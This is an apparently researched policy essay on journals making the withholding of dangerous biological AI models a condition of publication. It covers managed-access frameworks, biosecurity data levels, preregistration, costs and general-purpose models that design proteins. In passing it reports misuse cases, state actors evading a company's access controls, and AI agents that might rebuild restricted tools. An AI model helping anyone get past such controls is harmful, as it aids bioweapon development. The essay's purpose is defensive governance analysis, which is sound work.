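| Held back at publication | Code and weights | Some data and software |
| Main reason | Protecting a drug business | Preventing misuse |
| Who chose to withhold | The developers, with the editors' consent | The authors, with the editors' consent |
| Who holds the material now | Google controls the weights; the code is public | IBBIS |
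| Who decides on requests | Google | An expert committee at IBBIS |
| Test for access | Non-commercial use, at Google's discretion | Identity, affiliation and purpose |
| If refused | Google promises no explanation on its form | IBBIS gives reasons and accepts replies |

Any journal could do what Nature did with AlphaFold 3, since the editors only had to make an exception. As a result, a company decided on its own terms who could use its model. For a dangerous model, this would leave the decision to the people who have the most to gain from publicity or sales, although they also know the model best.

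The Science arrangement is a better precedent and would require little from the journal. Once an outside body holds the material, an editor could ask for confirmation of the deposit, much as editors ask for a trial's registration number. The main expense is the outside body. Trial investigators could use ClinicalTrials.gov for free because the US government paid for it, but Microsoft had to fund the IBBIS scheme for a single paper.

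Few academic laboratories could do that. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, told the National Academies workshop that independent academics and small start-ups lack the money for managed access and that governments would have to help. She has since reported that the organisation published a framework for tiered access in 2026 and plans a platform to demonstrate it.

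The material in the Science case was also easier to manage than a popular AI model would be. It mainly interests people who study or build screening software, so a committee can probably read each application carefully. Thousands of scientists may want a model like AlphaFold 3, and they will want it quickly. Every approved user who receives the weights can copy them, and a signed agreement only lets the holder complain afterwards. The holder could reduce this risk by running the model on its own computers and sending users only the results, but that would cost much more than storing files.

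Withholding material from later papers should at least take less time to arrange. Alexanian said in October 2025 that IBBIS was already discussing similar schemes with other groups that had potentially hazardous data. *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* (Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi, 2026) reports that a consortium founded in 2024 has since dealt with another study of possible weaknesses in screening. The consortium has drawn up standard data-sharing agreements and is setting up a permanent working group to coordinate future cases.

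Some developers restrict access without involving a journal or an outside holder. Biohub, an American research organisation, asks scientists to apply to use restricted keywords or sequences on its platform. Approval may take up to 30 days, according to its *Request for Research Access*. EvolutionaryScale, a start-up, removed millions of viral sequences from the training data of its protein model ESM-3 before publishing it. EvolutionaryScale's Nick Sofroniew told the National Academies workshop that outside experts had agreed fairly easily on the risks, perhaps because the company asked them to focus on concrete and immediate ones. But removing the sequences made the model worse at some tasks involving viruses, and so less useful to people developing vaccines.

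Journals may also act too late to keep a dangerous model from being released. Anthony Gitter, a computational biologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told the workshop that developers can release a model before they submit a paper, and that many of them "don't care about publications." The Microsoft team posted an early version of its paper ten months before the final one appeared in Science. If the team hadn't removed the sensitive details itself, they would have been public before Science and IBBIS could protect them.

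## Proposals of 2026 to control access to biological AI models

Journal editors can easily check whether a trial is registered. To check as easily whether authors have withheld a dangerous AI model, they would need a clear definition of the models covered and an outside body, like ClinicalTrials.gov, to confirm a simple fact about each model. IBBIS acted as the outside body for one paper in Science, but there was no general definition of the models covered. Two proposals from early 2026 come closer to a definition, one for biological AI models and the other for the data used to train them.

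### Managed access to models

In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) published its proposal, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). It draws on interviews and a workshop to describe three decisions for a developer: how risky the model is, how much of it to release, and how to check the people who ask for it.

A developer judges the risk by going through a list of ways someone might misuse eight kinds of tool and considering how much the new model would help. The risk level can rise if the developer used new experimental data that nobody else has, if the model produces designs very unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many kinds of organism.

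The developer then chooses whether to give users the full model or let them get results from it through an application programming interface (API) without receiving a copy. Carter and Butchello allow looser checks on API users because the host can watch for unusual patterns of use and keep safeguards in place.

| Risk level | Example | Who can have the full model | Who can use an API |
|---|---|---|---|
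| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Broad model of protein or genome sequences, not tested in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Redesigns one virus used in gene therapy so that it evades existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason |

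The checks on users also get stricter. For an "identifiable, legitimate" user, an automated check of an email address or phone number and evidence of an affiliation are enough. A user who must also have a reason for access might show identification or join a video call, and the host would look for publications or other signs that the person is a working scientist. If access is for a specific project, the host would check grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans. Carter and Butchello adapted these steps from the way DNA manufacturers screen their customers. At levels 3 and 4, a licence would also forbid users to pass the model on.

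Withholding the weights may not be enough, because, as Carter and Butchello point out, anyone with the code, the training data and enough computing power can build an equivalent model. A developer who publishes the code therefore also has to withhold the data, unless training costs more than others can afford. Carter and Butchello add that the code alone may be enough to judge the developer's contribution for publication, which would help a journal that wanted to publish the paper without the model.

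An outside body could confirm fairly easily that a host checks its users, but a model's risk level is much harder to confirm. Carter and Butchello say there are no established best practices for assigning levels, and that many developers lack the expertise for a full assessment. A developer who wants to release a model openly also has a reason to call it level 1. If editors had to decide whether the assigned level was right, they would be predicting misuse again, as they were under the 2003 agreement on dangerous biology.

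Carter and Butchello address their recommendations to funders, developers and the platforms that host models. They want funders to provide cheap computing for developers who manage access properly, and to pay for new platforms and standard licences. Funders have less guidance on which AI projects to support. NTI's (2026) advice on reviewing the biological risks of research proposals excludes AI-enabled biological design, for which NTI promises a separate framework.

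Carter and Butchello make no recommendations to publishers, although they say that others should work out best practices with them. Interviewees described journals mainly as an obstacle, because most require authors to make data and tools openly available. Several developers had negotiated with publishers over what they could withhold. A group at a US national laboratory, whose government sponsor had restricted access to its epidemic model, found few journals that would publish results without the model. One participant suggested that journals create or support managed access platforms for the tools and data they publish. Many journals would first have to relax their rules on openness, because authors could not make tools and data openly available while also restricting access to them.

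### Biosecurity Data Levels

The other proposal's first author was Doni Bloomfield of Fordham University's law school, and its senior author was Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University. It was published in *Science* on 5 February 2026, according to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by an academic at the University of Virginia. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), a workshop paper by an overlapping group (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues), also describes the scheme.

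The proposal restricts data so that most models can stay open. Pannu said in *Bioinfohazards*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that the benefits of academics sharing models and building on each other's work have kept people from applying security controls to models. Functional data, the most worrying kind, link changes in a virus to changes in how it behaves, such as how easily it spreads. Producing these data takes money, a laboratory and expertise, so there are fewer sources to control.

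| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Main control on access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below | None, or optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use |
| BDL-2 | Host range, crossover to people and similar properties, for viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Proof of identity |
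| BDL-3 | Spread, severity, and resistance to immunity or treatment, for viruses likely to infect people | Approval of each use |
| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become worse than natural strains | "Pre-screening" |

Pannu guessed that about 99 percent of biological data would fall in BDL-0, and that perhaps dozens of laboratories or fewer produce data in the top two levels. Nobody keeps a count of these laboratories, and she noted that private research is particularly hard to see.

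At BDL-3 and BDL-4, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure system in which they send their code to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. Britain's OpenSAFELY system already lets researchers analyse patients' records this way. Bloomfield and colleagues would also stop researchers from taking the weights of models trained on highly hazardous data out of this environment. Pannu said that anyone who shares such a model should do so securely, because otherwise the data controls would achieve little.

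Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the detailed rules. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting them, much as trial investigators register before enrolling anyone. A local or regional committee would then review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the Board would review the most concerning types of experiment. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would also cover private laboratories, unlike much existing US oversight, which applies only to institutions with government funding.

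The proposed Board would make the scheme easier to apply than the 2003 agreement, but the current definitions are vague. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing policies for requiring scientists to judge what is "reasonably anticipated" to result from an experiment, but their own levels cover data "reasonably anticipated to enable" an AI model to learn something. They say the Board should replace this wording with lists of virus families, types of data and quantities. An editor could use such lists, but nobody has agreed on any.

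The scheme covers only newly created data. This limit is realistic, because nobody can recall data that people have already copied, but it leaves a large gap. Pannu told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*) that some developers had voluntarily left virus data out of their models, but Axios points out that others can still take those models and train them further on data from the web.

### Does leaving out data work?

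Some evidence suggests that leaving data out of training weakens dangerous abilities. The best evidence comes from ESM3, because EvolutionaryScale trained versions with and without viral sequences and could compare them. The version without them did worse on some virus tasks. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes. Pannu, who worked on Evo 2, said that its performance on the relevant tasks was effectively random, but her team did not train a second version for comparison. Bloomfield and colleagues report that further training on the kind of data left out of Evo 2 improved its performance on such tasks, so leaving data out offers less protection if others can add it back.

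These results support the general idea of the scheme better than its details. The developers left out sequences and proteins, which mostly belong in BDL-1, while the strictest controls would apply to functional data. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that functional data matter most because it is hard to predict a virus's behaviour from its genome alone. They acknowledge that several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will do, and say they would have to revise the levels if models can learn enough this way. Many of the sequences are also already public, and so exempt. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) expects that biological AI tools will still need large datasets, but that doesn't settle which datasets to control.

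Restrictions could also slow the response to an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a second commentary from the University of Virginia, suggests that much of the early research on how the virus enters cells and evades antibodies might have been classified as BDL-3 or BDL-4. Researchers shared the first genome openly on 10 January 2020, and vaccine designers were using the early data within weeks. The Science article recommends that expert panels be able to lift restrictions during an outbreak, but a panel would have had to act in January 2020, before anyone knew how far the virus would spread. An automatic exemption when health authorities report a new outbreak would be faster, though it would also release the data when some of them might be most dangerous.

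### Earlier review through preregistration

*Biosecurity in an age of open science* (Smith and Sandbrink, 2022) had already suggested using preregistration, the recording of a dated research plan in advance, to make scientists think about misuse before they start. Preregistration websites could include questions about possible misuse. In high-risk fields, they could also request details of a hazard assessment, and journals could request evidence of it when scientists submit a paper.

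They also suggested registered reports, a type of article for which a journal reviews the plan before the work begins and promises to publish the results whatever they are. A biosecurity expert could review the plan alongside the usual reviewers, recommend safer ways to do or report the work, and if necessary advise against doing it. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* makes a similar suggestion about laboratory safety.

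Smith and Sandbrink's proposal is milder than the registration rule. They describe the expert review as advisory and do not propose that journals reject every paper without a prior assessment. They wrote about biological research in general, including code and data, rather than AI models in particular. But an assessment made before the work starts could shape what a developer builds, and journals could encourage such assessments by asking for a dated record.

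Preregistration suits studies that test a definite hypothesis, but much of the research that worries Smith and Sandbrink is exploratory, and researchers can't specify its methods in advance. This is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because a registry can accept exploratory studies. *Refining animal research* (Bert, Heinl and colleagues, 2019) describes one that accepts both exploratory and confirmatory studies, the Animal Study Registry, a free German service launched in 2019. An AI developer also usually knows what data a model will learn from before training it, even if nobody can predict everything the model will be able to do.

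Authors can also avoid journals by posting preprints, papers that they make public before peer review. Smith and Sandbrink found that the preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv screened for dangerous material, but that arXiv's published moderation policy did not mention security. They knew of at least one paper that appeared on arXiv after bioRxiv had declined it over public health concerns. They proposed that if one server flags a paper, the others should refuse to post it until it has been through suitable peer review. This might be easier to arrange than an agreement among journals, because there are far fewer major preprint servers. An agreement among servers would not stop a developer from posting a model's weights on another website.

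### Promotion and money

Academics currently have little reason to choose managed access. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* draws on its author's experience on promotion and tenure committees, which it says reward publications, open code and open weights. Persuading these committees to value open software took years, and most still wouldn't count a "managed access release" as a meaningful contribution. Because academic laboratories produce much of the latest work, the author worries that NTI's recommendations will be hard to establish there.

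As a partial answer, Smith and Sandbrink suggest that a repository can publish a permanent, citable description of restricted code or data, so that the creators get credit without releasing the code or data itself. They also want schemes that reward open science, such as badges on papers, to stop penalising scientists who withhold something for security reasons. Carter and Butchello add that an API can bring in users who lack the skill or the computers to run a model, and that a platform could let developers track how much people use their model. Committees would still have to decide to value such records.

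A condition of publication would change the incentives more directly. The committees that reward open weights also reward papers, so scientists would have a strong reason to withhold a dangerous model if leading journals required it. They would still give up some of the recognition that comes from open release, and might choose open release over a paper in a leading journal if enough other journals had no such rule.

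Managed access also costs money. Small organisations told Carter and Butchello about hosting bills and legal fees, and someone has to check users for as long as the model is available. The national laboratories they interviewed already had the computers, lawyers and staff. An ordinary university group may have none of these, and when a contract ends it may lose the only person who knows how the system works.

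*Know your scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that research institutions do much of the checking, an idea borrowed from the way banks verify customers to prevent money laundering. A researcher would apply through a university or company, which would confirm the person's identity and purpose. The model's host would decide which institutions to trust, and would still monitor use. If someone misused a model, other researchers at the institution that vouched for them could lose access. Small firms could find a sponsor or pay an outside body to vet them. Feldman and colleagues think a single request would add little to the approvals researchers already obtain. That seems right for researchers, but some institutions may be reluctant to answer for what their staff do with a model. The plan works only for hosted models, because people can run open models on their own computers.

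The total cost may be manageable because few models should need the strictest checks. Carter and Butchello expect fewer tools at levels 3 and 4 than at the lower levels. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for building a secure research environment, with user fees covering part of its running costs. Governments and funders would still have to agree to pay for shared services, but they would not be funding a separate system for every laboratory.

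Checks on legitimacy could also favour scientists at rich, well-known institutions, particularly over those in poorer countries. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person rather than software to make the decisions. Such criteria would help scientists with unusual careers, but they would make decisions less consistent and harder for outsiders to check.

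### An illustrative condition of publication

Parts of these proposals could be combined into a rule that an editor could apply without judging how dangerous a model is. The version below is an illustration, and none of the works discussed here proposes it in this form.

| Part | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Covered class | Any new AI model trained on functional data about viruses in BDL-3 or BDL-4, as defined by a published list, whether the data are new or already public |
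| Certificate | A statement that an approved host holds the weights and will give access only on the terms NTI recommends for risk level 4 |
| Issuer | A not-for-profit body, independent of the developer, that accepts applications from any country, meets a fixed deadline and allows appeals |
| Date | The developer registers the plan before training starts, and the issuer confirms the deposit before any preprint or public release |
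| Sanction | Participating journals will not consider the paper without a certificate issued in time |

Suppose a university group wants to predict how influenza viruses will change, using laboratory data that fall in BDL-3. Before training the model, the group enters the type of data and the name of the model's intended host in a public register, without describing anything dangerous. After training, it deposits the weights, and the certificate issuer confirms the deposit in the register. The group can then post a preprint and submit the paper. Peer reviewers try the model through the host, and the editor checks the list and compares the dates. A group that had already posted its weights online could never get a certificate.

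The rule identifies the models it covers by their training data because authors can state what data they used, whereas experts may disagree about what a model can do. It includes models trained on old data, which the Bloomfield group's scheme does not restrict, because a developer can still withhold a new model even if the data are public. The developer would then have to deposit the training code as well, or others might be able to rebuild the model.

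The conditions for the issuer resemble those the ICMJE set for trial registries. IBBIS has relevant experience, but it would need permanent funding and would have to stay out of cases where its own staff were authors. A US government body might deter foreign scientists. Some of Carter and Butchello's interviewees raised this concern about government platforms.

A certificate would show that the host had the weights, but not that the developers had deleted every other copy. Training the model inside a secure environment that does not let weights out would give better assurance but cost more. The covered class would also exclude a general model trained only on sequences, even if it turned out to be good at designing viruses. Including every such model would close that gap but affect far more scientists, many of whom work on nothing dangerous and would have good reason to object.

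## Which features of the registration rule would carry over to withholding models

If journals made withholding a dangerous model a condition of publication, they would be using the registration rule's method for a different purpose. The table compares such a rule with three earlier efforts by editors: trial registration, the 2016 data sharing proposal and the 2003 agreement on dangerous biology.

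| Feature | Trial registration | Data sharing proposal | Dangerous biology agreement | Withholding dangerous models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable trigger | Yes, two dates | Partly, since a link may lead to unusable data | No, editors predict misuse | Possible with a published list of what the rule covers |
| Outside registry | ClinicalTrials.gov, already running | Separate repositories with their own rules | None | IBBIS, on a small scale |
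| Shared deadline | Yes, in 2005 | Planned but never set | None | Possible, but only for new models |
| Cost to authors | Minutes | Preparing data and losing a head start | Losing a paper or part of it | Paying for a host and losing users and citations |
| Authors' need for journals | Strong for academics, weaker for companies | Strong for academics, weaker for companies | Strong for academics | Strong for academics, very weak for many companies |
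| Legal backing | Partial | For summary results only | None that bound journals | Voluntary consultation in the United States |
| Effect of partial compliance | Every entry helps | Every dataset helps | One leak can defeat a refusal | One public copy can defeat withholding |
| Reversibility | A late entry still has some value | Late data still have value | Nobody can recall published details | Nobody can recall released weights |

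Editors could copy the first three features with some preparation. The others depend on authors, governments and the nature of AI models, which editors can do much less about.

### A test, a registry and a date

Editors applying the registration rule only have to compare two dates. At a National Academies workshop in 2025, scientists discussed a screening method for computational biology that would also let most projects pass quickly. A "yes" to a question such as "Could this increase virulence?" would trigger a deeper review, according to the National Academies' *Challenges Related to the Dissemination of Biological Study Results, Models, and Tools* (2025). But answering that question requires predicting misuse, which caused problems for the 2003 agreement.

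Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory already reviews some of its computational research for possible misuse. Its representative, Jim Brase, said "we definitely do not have the tools that we need" to make release decisions consistently, according to the National Academies' *Potential Solutions and Considerations for Implementation* (2025). A list of restricted training data would make these decisions simpler, but editors can't copy the registration rule's best feature until somebody publishes one.

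Biologists are already used to depositing data before they publish. Many journals require authors to put genetic sequences in a public database such as GenBank, and workshop participants saw this requirement as a possible template for overseeing computational work. GenBank makes its contents public, though, whereas a host for AI models would have to restrict access. Dryad, a repository for research data, is closer to what a rule for AI models would need. Its staff check every submission for sensitive material, and when they decline one, they refer the authors to repositories with tighter access.

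Jennifer Gibson of Dryad thought tiered access would be relatively easy to set up technically. She thought the harder question was "Who should be responsible for making this happen?", and she did not think it should be the researchers. Officials never answered that question for the bird flu papers. IBBIS has taken on the responsibility for one study in Science, but with money from the company that led the research.

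A shared starting date would carry over less well. The ICMJE's journals avoided losing papers to each other by acting together, and editors could do the same for models. But the ICMJE gave investigators a year to register trials already under way, and many used it. A model whose weights are already public can't be withheld, so a rule on models could cover only new ones. A long notice period could do harm, because some developers might post their weights before the deadline. Editors would do better to announce the rule shortly before it took effect, once a host was ready.

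Complying would cost each developer much more than registering a trial does. That cost might matter less than it did for data sharing, which would have burdened everyone who ran a trial, because a narrow rule on models trained with the most worrying virus data would affect few research groups. A funder could also pay for a host that they all used.

### A late penalty for an early act

Several speakers at the workshop thought journals get involved too late to stop dangerous work. Michael Imperiale, who served on the NSABB during the bird flu dispute, said that "the publication stage is way too late in the process". He also said that most people who review papers for security don't really know what the concerns are, and that authors may try one journal after another until one agrees to publish.

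Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press said journals can and should be gatekeepers of information that should not circulate widely, but he also wanted risk analysis to start before anyone submits a paper. Brase worried about what happens after release, saying, "Once anybody gets access to it, it's out of your control." His point is true of model weights, but a host that offers a model only through an API can still cut off a user.

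The registration rule imposed its penalty at publication, but it got investigators to register their trials years earlier, before they enrolled patients. Editors could similarly require developers to record a risk assessment before training a model, and refuse papers from those who hadn't. Imperiale is right that review comes too late at journals whose editors first consider misuse when a manuscript arrives.

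Some workshop participants discussed a similar idea, in which researchers would register computational research in advance and assess its risks, with funding or publication requirements as an incentive. Gibson suggested that researchers could register a risk analysis with a funder, an institution or a preprint server and get academic credit for it. But the National Academies account says the discussions emphasised that extra requirements at the publication stage would probably not produce good behaviour. The universities' rush to register trials in 2005 is evidence against that view, at least for academics who learn of a requirement before they start work.

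A risk assessment is a weaker requirement than a trial registration. Even a carelessly completed registration makes a trial easier to find, but a careless risk assessment achieves almost nothing, and an editor can learn from its date only that someone wrote it on time. In 2005 the registry's software accepted outcomes such as "clinical response" from drug companies, and a developer could just as easily write "low risk".

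It is also unclear who should assess the risks. Imperiale said that researchers tend to be optimistic about the value of their work and often don't know its risks. He had not heard of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, until he joined the NSABB. But Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which funds and builds biological models, thought funders were less able to analyse risks than the researchers building the models.

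Even a good assessor can't foresee everything a model will do. One workshop participant gave the example of AlphaFold, which other scientists later used to help design proteins that attach to a chosen target. The participant thought AlphaFold's designers could not have anticipated this. A model assessed before training would therefore also need tests after training, before anyone released the weights.

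A developer's promise to withhold a model, entered in a public register before training, would be easier to enforce than an assessment, because an editor could check it without deciding whether the model is dangerous. Several workshop participants proposed starting with limited access and widening it. The developer could do this once tests had shown that the model was safe, but could not tighten access that had started out open.

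Funders can act even before a developer considers publication. The Nuclear Threat Initiative leads the Bio Funders Compact, launched in 2024, which encourages governments, foundations and investors to review biosecurity before they pay for research. If a funder refuses to pay for a dangerous model, nobody has to persuade its developer to withhold it. But the compact is voluntary, and a journal rule could reach academics whose funders haven't joined.

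### Ten groups and one release

If 90 percent of investigators register their trials, doctors can find 90 percent of the trials. The benefit of withholding isn't proportional to compliance in this way, because if nine groups withhold a dangerous model and a tenth posts a comparable one, anyone who wants such a model can get it.

Suppose ten groups can build comparable models, and each has a 90 percent chance of withholding its own over some period. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten withhold is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. With twenty groups, it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. The other figures below are calculated the same way.

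| Chance that each group withholds | Chance that none of 10 releases | Chance that none of 20 releases |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 2% | Less than 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |

In the study by Klatte and colleagues, investigators registered 69 percent of Swiss trials before enrolling anyone (top row). The registry was very useful at that level of compliance, but withholding would be almost useless. For a 90 percent chance that none of ten groups releases a model, each group would need about a 99 percent chance of withholding it. Compliance with the registration rule never came near 99 percent across medicine.

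These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows how many groups could build a given dangerous model or how likely each would be to release it. The calculation assumes that all the groups are equally likely to withhold, that one release is as bad as ten, and that each group decides independently.

Assuming that the groups decide independently probably understates how well a shared rule would work, because the rule would influence all of them at once. Suppose there is an even chance that the rule becomes a strong norm. If it does, each of ten groups withholds with a probability of 99 percent, and if it doesn't, each withholds with a probability of 81 percent. The average is still 90 percent, but the chance that none of the ten releases rises from 35 to about 51 percent. Competition could lower that chance, since the first group to release an open model while the others withhold would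 attract many users and citations.

The number of groups able to rebuild a model may also be growing, because AI systems can increasingly do the work. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of a general-purpose OpenAI model with its biological content filters turned off. The model excelled at several multi-step tasks, including reproducing published biological AI tools. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, warns that AI agents may become able to imitate restricted tools using scientific papers, public datasets and open software. This could weaken rules that rely mainly on restricting individual tools or datasets.

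Rebuilding a withheld model from its published description is a particular problem for journals, because their papers are supposed to explain methods well enough for others to repeat them. The scientists who protested about AlphaFold 3 in 2024 expected rebuilding it from the published outline to take months. If an AI agent can do this much faster, withholding the weights while publishing a full description protects less than it used to. An editor might have to check how much the paper reveals as well as where the weights are. That would require some of the judgement that a simple rule was supposed to avoid.

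### What a delay is worth

The calculation treats any release within the period as a complete failure, but a later release can be much better than an early one, and a rule that almost certainly fails in the end could still delay the first release by several years. Suppose each of ten groups has a 10 percent chance of releasing its model in any year, and could do so at any time. The first release would then come after about one year on average. If a journal rule cut each group's chance to 2 percent a year, the average wait would be about five years. With twenty groups, both waits would be half as long.

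Anthropic's limits on its AI model Claude Mythos Preview are evidence that people can make good use of the time gained by withholding a model. The general-purpose model proved unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 7 April 2026 the company said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead it gave access to large technology companies and other partners, and to more than 40 further organisations that build or maintain important software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company expected it would "not be long" before such abilities spread, so it wanted defenders to have them first.

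By June the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 more organisations. Someone still has to fix each flaw and users have to install the fix, but the partners could at least start before attackers had the same model.

Biological defences usually take longer. The closest equivalent to a software patch is an update to the screening programs that DNA manufacturers use, and in the Microsoft-led study the first such updates took a week or two. Vaccines, treatments and stronger disease surveillance can take years and might not work against whatever someone designs. A delay helps only if governments and companies use it to prepare. Guerra (2026) makes this case in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, an opinion article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists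 that calls for layers of defence before AI-enabled bioweapons become undeniably advanced.

Withholding a model can also help when a determined group could get round it, because getting round it takes effort. One workshop participant suggested that people acting without a government's support generally have fewer resources and may be easier to deter with access controls. A state, by contrast, could train its own model. Imperiale wanted a "Swiss cheese" approach, in which several imperfect controls together stop most of what each one would miss. A journal rule could reasonably be one of those controls, as long as nobody counted on it to stop everything.

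### What refusing the paper would achieve

Refusing to publish a paper suits a rule on dangerous models better than it suits the registration rule. Some editors objected to rejecting unregistered trials because doing so helps hide evidence that patients might need. Rejecting a paper that explains a dangerous model would keep the explanation from spreading, at least for a while, so sympathetic editors would have less reason to make exceptions.

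That advantage disappears once the weights are public. If a journal rejects the paper, the weights remain available, and readers lose a reviewed account of what the model can do, which people who defend against misuse might need. Some workshop participants described code repositories such as GitHub as especially "viral", because users can easily copy a project and build their own version. A developer who later took the files down could not remove those copies.

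By this stage a refusal is useful only as a warning to other developers, and the warning may be weak. Of the improperly registered trials that The BMJ's editors found among submissions from 2019 to 2021, 88 percent were eventually published, nearly always in another journal. A developer who expected similar odds after a refusal would have little reason to give up the benefits of an open release.

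Refusing to publish a paper could do more before the model's weights are released than after. Unlike an investigator who has already enrolled patients, a developer who missed a registration deadline but still has the only copies of the weights can repair most of the damage by giving them to an approved host. Editors should allow this and then consider the paper. A permanent ban, like the one in the original registration rule, would be a mistake here because a developer who could never publish in the participating journals would have less reason not to post the weights.

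Editors would have to treat a late deposit differently from a public release. A developer who deposits late, but before releasing anything, could explain the delay in the paper, as the ICMJE asks investigators to do when editors make an exception for a trial registered late. Editors would still refuse a paper from a developer who had already made the weights public. Developers who missed the deposit deadline would therefore still have a reason not to release their weights. Some developers would try to hide an earlier release, but outsiders could often expose them by finding the files online.

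### Developers who don't need a journal

Anthropic decided to restrict Mythos Preview without pressure or any other involvement from journals. It could also have released the model without an editor's permission. The company announced the restriction on its own website and chose the partners. In October 2026 it replaced the original arrangement with three levels of access for which security professionals can apply.

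OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* describes a model for life sciences research that the company has offered to eligible organisations worldwide since September 2026. Customers include the drug companies Amgen, Novo Nordisk and Moderna. To qualify, an organisation must do legitimate research with clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and limit use to approved people in secure systems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. These terms resemble managed access, though OpenAI also has commercial reasons for controlling the model.

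Drug companies had more reason to follow journals' rules than AI companies do. A doctor can't tell whether a drug works by trying it on a few patients, so a manufacturer benefits from publishing a trial in a journal that doctors trust. People can quickly see whether an AI model helps with their work by trying it, so an AI company can attract customers without a paper in Nature, though it may still like the prestige. Several workshop participants noted that industry researchers have limited incentives to publish in traditional journals and more freedom over how they release their work.

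Access controls run by companies have their own weaknesses. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its models in ways that might support the development of biological weapons (Bettelheim and Owens, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Axios, 2026). Two involved research to enhance dangerous viruses. Anthropic said it had disrupted all five, which it could do because it controls the systems its models run on. But it also said that state actors of concern "routinely evade our access controls". Someone who gets past these controls still doesn't get a copy of the weights, so the company can cut them off later.

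Journals would therefore have most influence over academics, and someone else would have to deal with companies. Trial registration was eventually divided in a similar way between the editors and the 2007 act. The United States had no equivalent law for AI models in September 2026, when Bettelheim and Owens described a system of voluntary consultations between AI developers and federal officials. They reported increasing calls for the government to review new models and set safety standards, possibly through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

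Existing rules on dangerous biology are of limited help. Some workshop participants took the US policy on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens as a starting point, but the government had rescinded it by the time the proceedings appeared. They thought computational work would need new approaches, because a model that is harmless on its own may become dangerous when someone combines it with other tools.

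Any law on withholding models would have to apply earlier in the process than the laws on clinical trials do, because a reminder sent after a dangerous release is too late. The 1997 act gave the editors ClinicalTrials.gov, and a government could similarly help journals before it regulated anyone by paying for a model host and publishing a list of restricted data.

### General-purpose models that design proteins

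A journal rule must also define which models it covers. In the early 2020s "biological AI model" was a fairly clear category, because programs that designed proteins could do little else and chatbots designed proteins badly. That distinction is now becoming less clear. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI announced that its general-purpose GPT-6 language models could design protein structures and sequences using reasoning and ordinary computer code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports laboratory evidence that designs attached to all five targets.

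*OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that in the first round, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9 percent) attached to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had reported 19 percent, although the two experiments are only roughly comparable.

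The task in a second round was to redesign sequences within existing proteins. Of 182 new sequences for the parts of six small antibodies that attach to a target, 128 (70 percent) worked. For fragments of five antibodies used as medicines, 179 of 272 new sequences (66 percent) still attached to their targets. On a computer test of designing proteins around a required feature, 43.7 percent of designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the standard, compared with 27.8 percent of RFdiffusion's. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the same kind of design.

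A journal that restricted only specialised biological models would not cover GPT-6.2, which can do some of the same things. These results aren't evidence that GPT-6.2 can design a dangerous virus, since designing a protein that attaches to a target is ordinary drug research and the model still needed specialised tools for part of the work. OpenAI also published the results as a paper on its own website, without going through a journal's editors.

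Other researchers are joining the two kinds of model. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) connected the general language model Qwen to an existing program for predicting protein structures. The combined model can answer in words or call on the structure program, which gets all its information about the protein from the language model. The training lowered accuracy on a set of 350 general questions from 77.4 to 70.3 percent. Calpha predicts the shapes of single proteins and does not design new ones. Still, an editor could reasonably classify it as either a language model or a biological model.

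A general model might also write a specialised one on request. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI now tests whether its models can invent new methods for predicting things like protein stability and gene regulation. A rule that classified models by type could fail to cover the general model, and could cover the specialised one only if its user wanted to publish.

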